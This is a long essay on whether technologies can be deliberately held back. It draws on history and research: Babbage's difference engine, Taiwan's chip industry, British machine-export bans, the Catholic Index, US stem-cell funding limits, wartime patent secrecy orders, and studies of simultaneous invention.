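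Babbage had meanwhile conceived the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose machine that would take its instructions from punched cards, and he refined the plans until he died in 1871. He never seriously tried to build it at full size. The work led him to design a simpler Difference Engine No. 2 between 1847 and 1849, which was meant to handle 31-digit numbers with a third as many parts as No. 1. He offered the plans to the government in 1852 but received no encouragement.

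Historians commonly blamed Babbage's failure to complete his difference engine on Victorian workshops, which they thought could not cut metal precisely enough. Swade found no evidence from Babbage's time for that explanation. The difference engine that the Swedish printer Georg Scheutz and his son Edvard completed in 1843 also casts doubt on it. They had read an account of Babbage's work, but the design was mostly their own. The machine had a wooden frame, and they built it with simple hand tools and a primitive lathe. It was smaller and cruder than Babbage's, but it worked. There was therefore more than one way to build a machine that calculated tables, and one of them needed far less precision than Babbage demanded.

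### What the Science Museum's engine proves

Swade, a curator at the Science Museum in London, led a project to settle the matter by building Difference Engine No. 2. The project began in 1985, and the calculating section completed its first full calculation on 29 November 1991. The museum added the printing mechanism in 2002.

Babbage's twenty main drawings were not enough to work from because they did not specify tolerances, materials, finish or methods of manufacture, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel*. A Victorian machinist would have supplied much of this from experience. That unwritten skill was no longer readily available, so the museum's engineers analysed surviving parts to choose a suitable bronze and commissioned fifty new drawings.

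The engineers also found mistakes in Babbage's design. The mechanism that carries a ten to the next column could not have worked as drawn, so they reversed some of its parts. Babbage had also left out a way to lock the number wheels after setting them. The engineers corrected these faults using only techniques that he could have used, and none of the faults affected the engine's basic logic.

To decide how precise its parts should be, the museum measured some that Clement had made for No. 1. They matched one another to within 1.5 to 2 thousandths of an inch, about the thickness of a thin sheet of paper. The museum made its own parts no more precise than nineteenth-century craftsmen could achieve, so the working engine is strong evidence that Babbage's logic was sound and that craftsmen of his time could make the individual parts precisely enough.

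The museum's engine is much weaker evidence that a Victorian workshop could have finished the job at an affordable price. The museum used computer-controlled machines to make thousands of repeated parts and welded pieces that Babbage would have had to forge. Even so, supposedly identical parts were not interchangeable, so the engineers adjusted them by hand to within a few thousandths of an inch. The assembled engine then kept jamming for months. Clement's men would have had to do the same fitting on parts they had cut by hand-guided methods. The best surviving parts show how accurately his workshop could cut metal, but not how long it took or how many pieces it spoiled.

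The museum also built an easier engine than No. 1, which had about three times as many parts. Nobody has tested the Analytical Engine at full size. Five computer companies sponsored the museum's calculating section, which cost just under £300,000. When its engineering contractor went bankrupt in June 1990, the museum hired the project's two engineers the next morning and sent orders to other manufacturers that afternoon. Babbage could not replace Clement so easily. His engine failed because he lacked a manageable supplier and a patient buyer, which are as necessary for making a device as materials like bronze.

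### A toaster made by one person

In 2009 the design student Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials, to show how much an ordinary product depends on other people's work. The Marginalian (2011) reports that the shop toaster he took apart had 404 parts. He reduced its hundred or so materials to five: iron, copper, nickel, mica and plastic. Dezeen's *The Toaster Project by Thomas Thwaites* reports that he spent nine months and £1,187.54 making what he described as a "half-baked, handmade pastiche" of a toaster that sold for less than £5.

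Thwaites's rules required him to start from raw materials and do everything himself. He first tried to smelt iron by a fifteenth-century method, using a chimney pot, hair-dryers and a leaf blower, but the metal was not pure enough. He then found a 2001 patent on industrial smelting and processed ore in a microwave oven. Marketplace (2009) quoted him calling the old method "about the level of technology we can manage when we're acting alone", though he thought a few more attempts would probably have succeeded. But even his first attempt depended on other people's work, because he had not made the leaf blower.

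This was a design project rather than an experiment, and one beginner's difficulties are weak evidence of what a trained team could do. Still, its roughly 300-fold difference in cost illustrates how much specialisation and mass production save. A product with so many prerequisites can still be hard to block. Thwaites obtained iron ore by telephoning a mine and asking. Most of a toaster's materials have many suppliers, so a government that wanted to prevent toasters would find few points where it could cut off supply.

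### Do complex tools need large populations?

Skills have to pass from person to person, and some anthropologists think small groups cannot keep difficult ones. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, modelled this to explain why Tasmanians lost some of their tools. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool, while Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from after about 3,500 years ago.

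In Henrich's model, N people each try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the copies vary, with a spread of β, and a few turn out better than the original. The next generation copies the best of those. With the probability distribution he chose, average skill changes in each generation by

β(ln N + 0.577) − α.

A larger group has an advantage because it is more likely to include an unusually good copy of a skill. If the typical copy falls short of the original by seven times the spread among copies, a group needs roughly 600 learners to maintain the skill. If it falls short by nine times the spread, the group needs about 4,500. A shrinking group would therefore lose its hardest skills first and might keep improving at easy ones.

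Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, tested the idea on fishing tools from ten Pacific island groups at about the time of early European contact. Islands with larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. Ridley, in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*, compares the extremes. Hawaii, with 275,000 people, had seven times as many tools as Malekula, with 1,100, and its tools were twice as complex. Contact between islands also mattered. Yap traded widely and had 43 tools, while the remote Santa Cruz group, with nearly as many people, had 24. However, ten island groups is a small sample, and the islands differ in many ways besides population.

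Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and its use for Tasmania. They point out that children in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and simulations of that kind of learning show no link between population and skill. A loss of skill should also have affected the harder crafts first, but the Tasmanians went on making seaworthy canoes and woven baskets after they gave up bone points, which are easy to make.

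Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that compared population with at least one rival explanation, such as the risk that food supplies will fail. Two supported the population hypothesis and six did not. One of the two was Kline and Boyd's. The other, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found that population accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tool types among 40 farming and herding societies, and 39 per cent of the variation in the total number of tool parts. Neither study allowed for specialisation. Large societies tend to have full-time smiths and carpenters, who may make complex tools because they practise more, whatever the size of the population they learned from.

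The dispute remains open. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, replied that the critics had misunderstood the work and ignored much of the evidence. Vaesen, one of the critics, had earlier found in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) that the model largely held up under more cautious assumptions. Evidence that larger populations always have better tools is weak, but the objections do not rule out an effect among farmers and traders.

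Neither side's data come from industrial economies, where people write instructions down and buy what they cannot make. Specialisation probably matters more there. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a modelling paper from 2023, finds that dividing a population into specialised guilds may increase the number of things it can make but also make skills easier to lose. A country where only three people can do a particular job may have a more advanced economy than one where everybody does everything, but it loses that skill if those three leave.

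### Which industries a country can reach

Researchers can use trade statistics to study what modern industries need without listing every skill and supplier. Hidalgo, Klinger and colleagues (2007), in *The Product Space Conditions the Development of Nations*, reasoned that if two products require similar things, the same countries will tend to export both. Fresh fruit exporters need cold stores and plant-health inspectors, which also help vegetable exporters, while an oil pipeline helps neither.

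A country counts as an exporter of a product here only if the product makes up a larger share of its exports than of world exports. The proximity of two products is the smaller of two probabilities: that an exporter of the first also exports the second, and that an exporter of the second also exports the first. If 20 countries export X, 40 export Y, and 15 export both, the probabilities are 15/20 = 0.75 and 15/40 = 0.375, so the proximity is 0.375.

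Taking the smaller of the two probabilities prevents a rare product from appearing close to everything. If only one country exported X, and it was one of 40 that exported Y, the chance of Y given X would be 1, but the chance of X given Y would be 1/40.

Hidalgo and colleagues calculated the proximity of every pair among 775 products. Nearly two-thirds of the values were below 0.2. Machinery, metal products and chemicals formed a dense core, while products such as farm produce lay further out with fewer close neighbours. Rich countries mostly exported products in the core. Countries tended to move into products near those they already exported. If a country's closest existing export had a proximity of 0.1 to a new product, the country almost never began exporting the new product within five years. At 0.8, the chance was about 15 per cent.

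A simulation by Hidalgo and colleagues shows how much a country's starting place can matter. Chile and South Korea could move repeatedly to any product whose proximity to one they already made met a set threshold. At a threshold of 0.55, both reached the core, but Korea got there much sooner. At 0.6, Korea took four rounds to reach it and Chile spread very slowly. At 0.65, Chile could not move at all.

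A country choosing its next industry would therefore do well to look among the neighbours of what it already exports. The nearest product is not always the best choice, because it may have no other neighbours, while a harder move towards the core could open up many more industries later. Proximity also does not guarantee success. Even at a proximity of 0.8, most countries had not made the move after five years.

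These correlations do not show why two products go together. Lemons and oranges need the same climate, so a cold country that learned to grow one under glass would not thereby become an exporter of the other. Proximity also cannot show which product is a prerequisite for the other, because it is the same in both directions. In the example, three-quarters of the countries exporting X also export Y, which might mean that X depends on Y, but taking the smaller number discards that clue. The map also covers only goods that somebody already exports, so it contains no information about industries that do not exist yet.

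### Taiwan builds a chip industry

In 1974 Taiwan's government adopted a plan to make integrated circuits, with a budget of about 10 million US dollars over four years. American companies had assembled electronics in Taiwan since the 1960s, and the island had engineers, some of whom had studied or worked in the United States. But it had no company that could manufacture chips.

Taiwan's government bought the technology and training the country lacked. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute licensed a manufacturing process, well behind the best then in use, from the American company RCA and sent several dozen engineers to RCA's plants to learn it. The training was as important as the licence, since written instructions leave out much of what keeps a production line running. The equipment also came from abroad. A pilot factory opened in 1977 and made chips for electronic watches,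 an undemanding product with ready buyers. In 1980 the institute spun this work off as a company, United Microelectronics.

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design, followed in 1987, 13 years after the plan. It needed more than ten times the original budget. The state provided nearly half of the capital, and the Dutch company Philips provided more than a quarter, along with technology. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments. TSMC did not overtake Intel in leading-edge manufacturing until the late 2010s.

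Taiwan's case shows that a government can build an industrial base on purpose, at least under favourable conditions. The plan began with work close to what Taiwan's people already did, and it lasted long enough for skills to accumulate. It also depended on foreigners who were willing to sell, teach and buy. The case does not show what Taiwan could have done if RCA and every comparable company had refused. Nor does it show how many similar plans fail, since it was chosen in hindsight as a success.

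### Britain tries to keep its machines at home

Britain tried for more than a century to keep its industrial base from spreading. A law of 1719 punished people who enticed skilled workers to go abroad, and later laws banned the export of many textile machines and tools. Parliament lifted the restrictions on workers in 1824 and those on machinery in 1843.

The laws did not keep the skill in Britain. Samuel Slater learned to run cotton-spinning machines as an apprentice in Derbyshire and left for the United States in 1789. Merchants in Rhode Island already had spinning machines but could not make them work well. Slater rebuilt the equipment from memory, with the help of local craftsmen, and had it running by the end of 1790. In about 1799 another emigrant, William Cockerill, began making wool-spinning machines in what is now Belgium, and his family's works went on to supply machinery to other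 parts of Europe. Continental buyers could then get such machines even if Britain banned their export.

About 21 years passed between Richard Arkwright's 1769 patent on the spinning frame and Slater's working machines. The ban may have caused some of this delay, but so may the American war of independence, scarce capital and cheap British cloth, and the dates alone are not enough to separate their effects. British machine makers lost foreign orders because of the restrictions and campaigned for repeal, while many textile manufacturers wanted to keep the machines from their competitors.

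Britain remained the world's largest exporter of cotton goods for decades after 1843, even though foreigners could by then freely buy its machines and hire its mechanics. Lancashire's concentration of experienced workers, machine makers, repair shops and merchants, which no single emigrant could take with him, is a likelier explanation than Britain's earlier ban on exporting machines. The ban cannot explain a lead that lasted decades after it ended.

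## Whether a society can limit some research and keep the freedom to innovate

Britain's export laws applied to machines that already existed. A government that wants to prevent an invention has to interfere earlier, with research, and many liberals argue that it can't do this selectively. They say nobody can foresee what a line of research will yield, so a government that stops it doesn't know what it is giving up. They also say a government strong enough to stifle one invention will stifle others.

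### The argument from unpredictability

The philosopher Karl Popper turned the claim about ignorance into a logical argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict that growth scientifically, because anyone who could state tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

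The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi applied a similar idea to science policy. *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962) compares scientists to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle, who work fastest when each can see what the others are doing and respond to every new opening. If they all had to wait for one manager's orders, the helpers would add almost nothing. Polanyi also recalls a BBC programme in January 1945, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded, on which neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for Einstein's theory of relativity. The example slightly overstates his case, since the bomb's builders relied more on experiments with uranium than on Einstein's theory, but two very well-informed people did fail to foresee the bomb.

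Polanyi worried about society's freedom as well as lost discoveries. His *The Republic of Science* presents free cooperation among scientists as a simplified model of a free society, and on Hartl's reading in *Michael Polanyi on Freedom of Science* (2012), he believed that state control of science would lead to the collapse of freedom everywhere else. Hartl takes this warning seriously but favors a more moderate conclusion. Soviet history supports the moderate version, because it shows that a state can wreck one science and remain strong in another. The Soviet government suppressed genetics in 1948, with lasting damage to the country's biology, yet it tested an atomic bomb the next year and launched the first satellite in 1957. The case can't show whether control of science would destroy a free society, because the Soviet Union was not one to begin with.

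Popper's argument is about discoveries that nobody has made yet. A government can forbid a known act, such as infecting prisoners with a disease, without forecasting future knowledge, but it can't count the benefits it gives up. If nobody can foresee what research will yield, nobody can promise that the results will be safe either, so ignorance alone is not a reason for either freedom or restriction. Polanyi's side must also claim that people can correct the mistakes of free research more easily than the mistakes of a ban.

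Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free by default to try new technologies, and that society should deal with most harms after they appear, through courts, competition and targeted rules. Anyone who wants to restrict an invention in advance must make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. He argues that people learn things from trial and error that they can't learn from forecasting, and that policies based on worst cases also prevent the best outcomes. His main example is the commercial internet, which grew up in the United States without a licensing authority. His argument is strong when errors can be reversed, as when a company withdraws a faulty app, but weaker when they can't, as when a virus escapes. Since Thierer accepts restrictions to prevent serious harm, he and advocates of precaution disagree largely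 about how much evidence is needed to justify them.

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr offers a different reason why suppression has often failed. He argues that early modern Europe benefited from being politically divided but intellectually connected. Its rulers rarely coordinated their bans, and scholars in different states read one another's work. Descartes did most of his writing in the Dutch Republic, and Galileo, under house arrest near Florence, had his last major book published in Leiden. On this account, no single ruler could suppress work across Europe, even though its rulers were not especially tolerant. A single country could still ruin its own science. Mokyr's argument applies to prudent bans as much as to foolish ones, because a researcher can escape either by crossing a border.

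### Limits on ideas

The Catholic Church's Index of prohibited books is the best-measured case of broad control. For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*, Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. They counted each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions, and checked which authors the Church had censored. The table gives the median number of publications per published scholar.

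| Period | Italy | Great Britain and Ireland | All Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–1469 | 72 | 15 | 27 |
| 1470–1539 | 93 | 77 | 53 |
| 1540–1609 | 73 | 146 | 61 |
| 1610–1679 | 40 | 210 | 59 |
| 1680–1749 | 27 | 137 | 51 |

Italy's decline began at about the time Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. The timing is weak evidence that censorship caused the decline, because Italy also suffered plague, war and a loss of trade to the Atlantic ports. The censored authors' publication counts are stronger evidence. Among scholars of 1470–1539, the median censored author had nearly 1,200 publications, about 13 times the median for all authors. By 1680–1749 the ratio had fallen to about six. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that the most talented scholars had turned to safer subjects.

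In a model used to estimate the effect of Church censorship, each generation reads a sample of the previous generation's books, keeps the best ideas and tries to improve on them. Printers choose between books that comply with Church doctrine and books that don't, and the Church removes some of the non-compliant ones. The next generation has fewer non-compliant books to learn from, so it produces fewer of its own. The model fits the data best if the Church removed 18 per cent of non-compliant books. That was enough to cut the share of non-compliant authors from 52 per cent in the early sixteenth century to 29 per cent by the last period. Without censorship, the share in the model is 62 per cent.

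In the model, the average logarithm of publications per Italian scholar would have been 43 per cent higher by 1680–1749 without censorship, or 27 to 59 per cent higher under other assumptions. Since the average logarithm rises from 4.2 to 6.0, a typical scholar would have had about six times as many publications, not 43 per cent more. That would have put Italy slightly ahead of Britain, so censorship in effect accounts for the whole gap between them. This is hard to accept without reservation. The model allows for falling incomes, which account for a much smaller loss, but it leaves out other possible causes, such as the power of the guilds, and the figure for censorship may include their effects. In the model's favour, it roughly reproduces Britain's rise when Blasutto and de la Croix set censorship to zero and start Britain with less knowledge.

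Half of the estimated loss came from talented people moving into work that complied with the Church's rules. Michelangelo Ricci, a competent Roman mathematician, changed subject and became an authority on Church law. Nobody can be sure why he did, but mathematics could lose people like him without the Church banning it. The Index was also deliberately broad. One part named authors whose entire output the Church condemned, including books they had not yet written. Its scope also grew over time. Pope Clement VII liked Copernicus's ideas when he heard of them in 1533, but the Church declared them heretical in 1616, and it also came to oppose atomism and parts of the mathematics that led to calculus.

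Europe developed calculus despite the Jesuits' campaign against infinitely small quantities. The historian Amir Alexander has suggested that there would have been no calculus if the Jesuits had won. Judith Grabiner, a historian of mathematics, replied that seventeenth-century mathematics had too much momentum for philosophical objections to stop it. The Church also struggled to enforce its bans outside Italy. This roughly fits Mokyr's account, which would predict a heavy loss in the country where the bans were enforced and a much smaller one for the continent.

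### The Ottoman ban that may not have happened

The Ottoman Empire used to be the standard example of rulers refusing a technology. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485, Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, and Turkish Muslims had no press until 1727. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottomans adopted in the nineteenth century and historians gave scholarly credibility in the twentieth. She concludes that the available sources do not support a ban, according to a passage in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023). She thinks European scholars believed the Ottomans were inadequate and wanted to explain why the Ottomans did not print.

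Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul for more than two centuries by 1727, when the first Turkish-Muslim press opened with the sultan's support. His decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. But printing in Turkish and Arabic did not begin in earnest until the nineteenth century, and a ban can't explain the delay after 1727. Titleman's *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History* lists historians' proposed reasons for the late start, which include royal decrees but also the opposition of scribes, a weak market and the difficulty of printing Arabic script. European printers tried to sell Islamic books in the sixteenth century, with poor results. *The beginnings of printing in the Ottoman capital* attributes this to their neglect of the fine lettering that readers valued almost as much as the contents.

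If weak demand was the main obstacle, the Ottoman press, like Babbage's engine, lacked a willing buyer. Historians could still find a decree banning it, and official disapproval may have discouraged printers even without a ban. But the case is now poor evidence that a ruler's ban can hold back a technology for 240 years.

### Limits on funding

Modern democracies usually restrict something narrower than a body of ideas. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but research on them was controversial because scientists obtain them from embryos. The policy did not forbid any experiment, and scientists with private money could go on creating new lines.

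Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect by counting later papers that cited 16 founding articles on these cells. They compared these with citations to 51 founding articles on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but only stem cell research faced new limits. If American work had lost ground to foreign work in both fields, the likely cause would have been the general growth of science abroad, whereas a loss in stem cells alone would suggest that the policy was responsible.

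American stem-cell research fell 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was about 59 per cent in 2002–2003 and 29 per cent in 2004–2007, and was no longer statistically detectable by 2007. Researchers at the 25 leading universities recovered almost completely, but those elsewhere did not. Harvard set up a stem-cell institute in 2004, had received about $50 million in donations by 2006, and kept the work physically separate from federally funded research. Other scientists worked with colleagues abroad, and papers with both American and foreign authors declined in 2001 but not afterwards.

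Part of the damage may have come from uncertainty. American output was already 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001, although Bush announced his policy only in August and a project usually takes six months to a year to reach publication. The new administration had put stem-cell grant applications on hold while it decided on a policy. Furman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this uncertainty from that of the policy itself. Their method also misses any new line of research that did not build on the founding articles.

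It is less clear whether the limits harmed other research. Some laboratories could switch to adult or animal stem cells, which would have helped those fields. But many laboratories worked with several kinds of cell, and the American share of research in those fields also slipped from 2003. The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads* reports that Fred Gage of the Salk Institute needed private money and a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment, which he said took resources away from other things. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argues instead that the policy increased total funding by drawing in states, companies and charities. State money can't have started the recovery, because little of it had arrived by 2004, but Harvard's experience suggests that donors replaced some of the withheld federal money.

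The limits therefore did more to change who did the research than to stop it. That outcome depended on rich donors, a popular field and foreign laboratories working under looser rules. A funding limit on unfashionable research could last much longer.

### Limits on disclosure and sale

A secrecy order stops an inventor from telling anyone about an invention but does not ban the invention itself. During the Second World War the US Patent Office issued more than 11,000 of these orders, about one for every 25 patent applications, on inventions including radar, codes and synthetic materials. An inventor who broke an order risked two years in prison. The government lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945, so *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) could compare inventions that had been secret for different lengths of time.

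The secrecy orders worked, in that new technical terms from the titles of secret patents seldom appeared in print until the war ended. But companies that received many orders shifted their patenting to other kinds of technology, and the change lasted until at least 1960, about 15 years after the orders ended. Some companies stopped patenting for a time. The effects were greater for firms outside the wartime research programme, which had no government customer, and smaller for large firms. Inventions kept secret for a long time also led to fewer later inventions. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019), citing an earlier version of the study, reports that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15 per cent more citations than those filed in 1940, which could have spent five years under an order.

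Gross's evidence from the chemical company Du Pont suggests that the wartime orders also kept products off the market for a while. The orders therefore deprived inventors of income from sales as well as keeping other inventors from building on their work, so the study can't show how much an ordinary sales ban, which still lets everyone read about the invention, would discourage research.

Secrecy orders were easier to issue than to lift. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed sensitive applications could trigger an order, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office withdrew it. Officials risked little by keeping a harmless invention secret, but they might have helped the enemy by releasing a dangerous one. The Patent Office withdrew few orders until the last year of the war. A limit on research can therefore last longer than the reason for it, even if no official is trying to extend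 their own power.

After the war, the United States limited its power to keep inventions secret, which suggests that such powers do not always grow. A 1951 law kept secrecy orders but let inventors appeal, and made each order expire after a year unless an agency renewed it. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. But the House of Representatives also raised the possibility of extending the orders to protect American companies from foreign competitors, and the Patent Office asked for public comments in 2012. Firms and lobbying groups objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and drive research away from the American patent system.

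### Limits on particular experiments

Advocates of precaution reply to Polanyi and Thierer that free societies already forbid some experiments and still have plenty of science. In 1947 the judges at the trial of Nazi doctors in Nuremberg declared that experiments on people require their voluntary consent. American officials nevertheless went on watching untreated syphilis in Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, until 1972. In 1974 Congress required institutions that received federal health research money to have boards review their experiments on people. Medical research has grown enormously since then. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold live smallpox virus, and the World Health Organization oversees their work with it. Virologists elsewhere still study other viruses.

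These examples show that a limit on some research need not halt research in general, but limits still have drawbacks. Review boards delay harmless studies as well as dangerous ones, and nobody can observe how medicine would have developed without them. Even a carefully worded limit can stop work it was not meant to stop. In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It soon had to exempt several projects that public health officials wanted, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of each proposal. Officials could identify the affected projects and let them resume, which was impossible for the mathematics that Italian scholars never attempted.

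Limits on experiments stay narrow because they cover specific acts that an inspector can recognise. For the same reason, they do little to prevent a technology that can be developed in several ways. A government that tries to block every way by banning more experiments eventually has to forbid a whole subject. It would then face the problem that the Index created in Italy, where able people avoided even permitted work that was close to what was forbidden.

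## Whether someone else will invent it anyway

If a scientist drops a dangerous project, or a government forbids it, a rival not bound by that decision may finish it the next year. The second premise of the determinist argument generalizes this worry. It holds that once the inventions a technology depends on exist, several people will invent it independently.

### The lists of simultaneous inventions

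The best-known evidence is the list in Ogburn and Thomas's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922) of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions become inevitable once their preconditions exist, whoever the inventors are. The sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples by 1961, according to (Roughly) Daily (2025).

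Merton argued that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. He thought many of them would have been made twice if a second scientist had not heard the news and stopped. In *What Technology Wants*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions when he saw that several other authors had started on them. Merton's point is reasonable, but it makes his claim hard to test, because anyone can describe a discovery made only once as a duplicate that somebody abandoned.

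In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Mark Lemley (2011), a law professor at Stanford, extends the argument to the most celebrated inventions. He examines the steamboat, the telegraph, the sewing machine and others, and finds several independent inventors behind nearly all of them. He suggests that this happens because inventors respond to the same demand, or because a part suddenly becomes cheap, as when better batteries let everyone make portable versions of devices that used to need a socket. Inventions also build on earlier ones, so people who have reached the same step are likely to try the next at about the same time. Lemley accepts that some inventions have only one source, often because they came from an accident or an error in an experiment.

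### Aluminium and the telephone

Until the 1880s aluminium was a luxury, because manufacturers needed expensive sodium to extract it. In February 1886 Charles Martin Hall, a recent graduate of Oberlin College in Ohio, dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, and passed an electric current through it to obtain the metal. Paul Héroult, a Frenchman, patented the same process in April, so the world would have waited about two months longer if Hall had given up.

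Neither man knew of the other's work, as Barnett and colleagues stress in the Mechanize essay, but both were trying to improve on the same industrial process, developed by the French chemist Henri Sainte-Claire Deville. Deville and the German chemist Robert Bunsen had each made a little aluminium with an electric current in 1854, when current came from batteries and cost far too much for manufacturing. By the 1880s dynamos supplied it cheaply. Hall still made the discovery with batteries, but dynamos made it worth looking for. Barnett and colleagues claim that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible, but the aluminium case fits a narrower claim, that they emerge soon after they become profitable.

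The telephone is the more famous coincidence, but its history is less clear. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that entitled an inventor to hear of any rival application. Barnett and his co-authors report that the patent office recorded Bell's papers fifth that day and Gray's thirty-ninth, but Kelly writes that Gray filed three hours before Bell. Bell first got a telephone to work in March, using a liquid transmitter that resembled one in Gray's caveat. Gray's supporters have accused Bell of copying ever since. Nobody has proved the charge, but if it is true, the best-known case of simultaneous invention was partly theft.

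Even so, the telephone had plenty of other potential inventors. Bell and Gray were both looking for ways to send several telegraph messages along one wire. According to Lemley, Philip Reis had built a transmitter in 1860, and Thomas Edison was also experimenting with varying the strength of the current. When the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888, three of the seven judges thought that another man, Daniel Drawbaugh, had invented the telephone first. In a country full of telegraph companies, somebody would very probably have invented it within a few years.

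### Testing the lists

Ogburn and Thomas went looking for duplicates, and their list of 148 can't show how common duplicates are because nobody knows how many inventions those were drawn from. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, collects studies that start from a whole population of ideas. The table gives the results he reports or derives from them.

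| What researchers counted | Share duplicated |
|---|---|
| US patent applications in a dispute over who invented first | 0.02% |
| Scientists' research projects, from a 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | at most 5.6% |
| US patents reinvented during a later decade | roughly 8% at most |

None of these figures is exact. The patent disputes leave out inventors who gave up before applying, and the protein figure leaves out teams that stopped before finishing a structure. The 8 per cent is Clancy's rough estimate from rejected applications, and he puts little weight on it. But these errors would have to be enormous for duplication to be the normal case.

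Clancy then calculates how long a dropped idea might go unpublished. If the chance that someone else publishes it stays at 2 to 3 per cent a year, the probability that it is still unpublished after 20 years is between about 0.54 (0.97²⁰) and 0.67 (0.98²⁰). At 10 per cent a year, the probability falls to about 0.12 (0.9²⁰). He thinks the higher rate is plausible for important ideas because more people look for them. In structural biology, the group of related proteins that attracted the most submissions had almost 50 times as many as the typical group. Papers on proteins whose structures several teams had solved received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

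A famous argument that inventions are inevitable also gives reason to doubt it. The psychologist Dean Simonton counted how many discoveries had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. He found that the numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern produced by rare chance events. Kelly takes this as a sign that inventors are interchangeable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had used the same distribution in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), where he imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples. If each apple attracts m hands on average, the share that attracts exactly k hands is e^(−m)m^k/k!. With m = 1, 18 per cent of the apples attract two hands and 8 per cent attract three or more, which roughly matched Merton's cases. But 37 per cent attract none, so the model also predicts that many discoveries go unmade, at least until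 more people look for them. The model treats all discoveries alike, however, whereas people pursue the bigger ones first.

How many people count as having invented something also depends on how narrowly the invention is defined. Lemley writes that Edison "did not invent the light bulb in any meaningful sense", because William Sawyer and Albon Man already had one with a carbonised paper filament. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (2011) replies that he has his facts wrong. Courts found Sawyer and Man's patent invalid, and their lamps lasted only a few hours, which made them useless as a product. Kelly mentions a history of Edison's lamp that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. Far fewer people invented a lamp that customers would pay for than invented a glowing wire in a glass bulb.

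Separate inventions of the same thing on these lists can also be years apart. Most of Ogburn and Thomas's inventors reached their result in the same decade as their rivals, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. A government may find a decade's delay worthwhile, even though a historian would consider the inventions nearly simultaneous.

Finally, the inventors on these lists were rarely isolated from one another. Ione (1999) explains in the encyclopedia entry *Multiple Discovery* that the concept is meant to convey how scientists' discoveries grow out of continual exchange within a community. Even wartime secrecy did not give historians a case of fully independent discovery. Kelly describes six nuclear teams in the Second World War that each found the four-factor formula, which physicists use to work out whether a reactor can sustain a chain reaction. The teams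 worked in isolation, but all of them had read the papers on fission published openly in 1939.

When communication between countries broke down, their scientists' research topics diverged. Clancy summarises a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger of science during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent. The titles of papers show that the two sides' topics became less alike every year until the war ended. The Cold War divided scientists for much longer. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could help, though Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on similar problems. These cases concern the details of a science more than its main results, and Clancy doubts that the Soviet collapse transformed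 the quality of mathematics.

### Replacing a person and replacing a society

Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process for making aluminium, so either man was replaceable. But both drew on the same body of knowledge and worked for the same market, so we can't infer from their case what would have happened if every country with a chemical industry had forbidden the work or had no use for aluminium.

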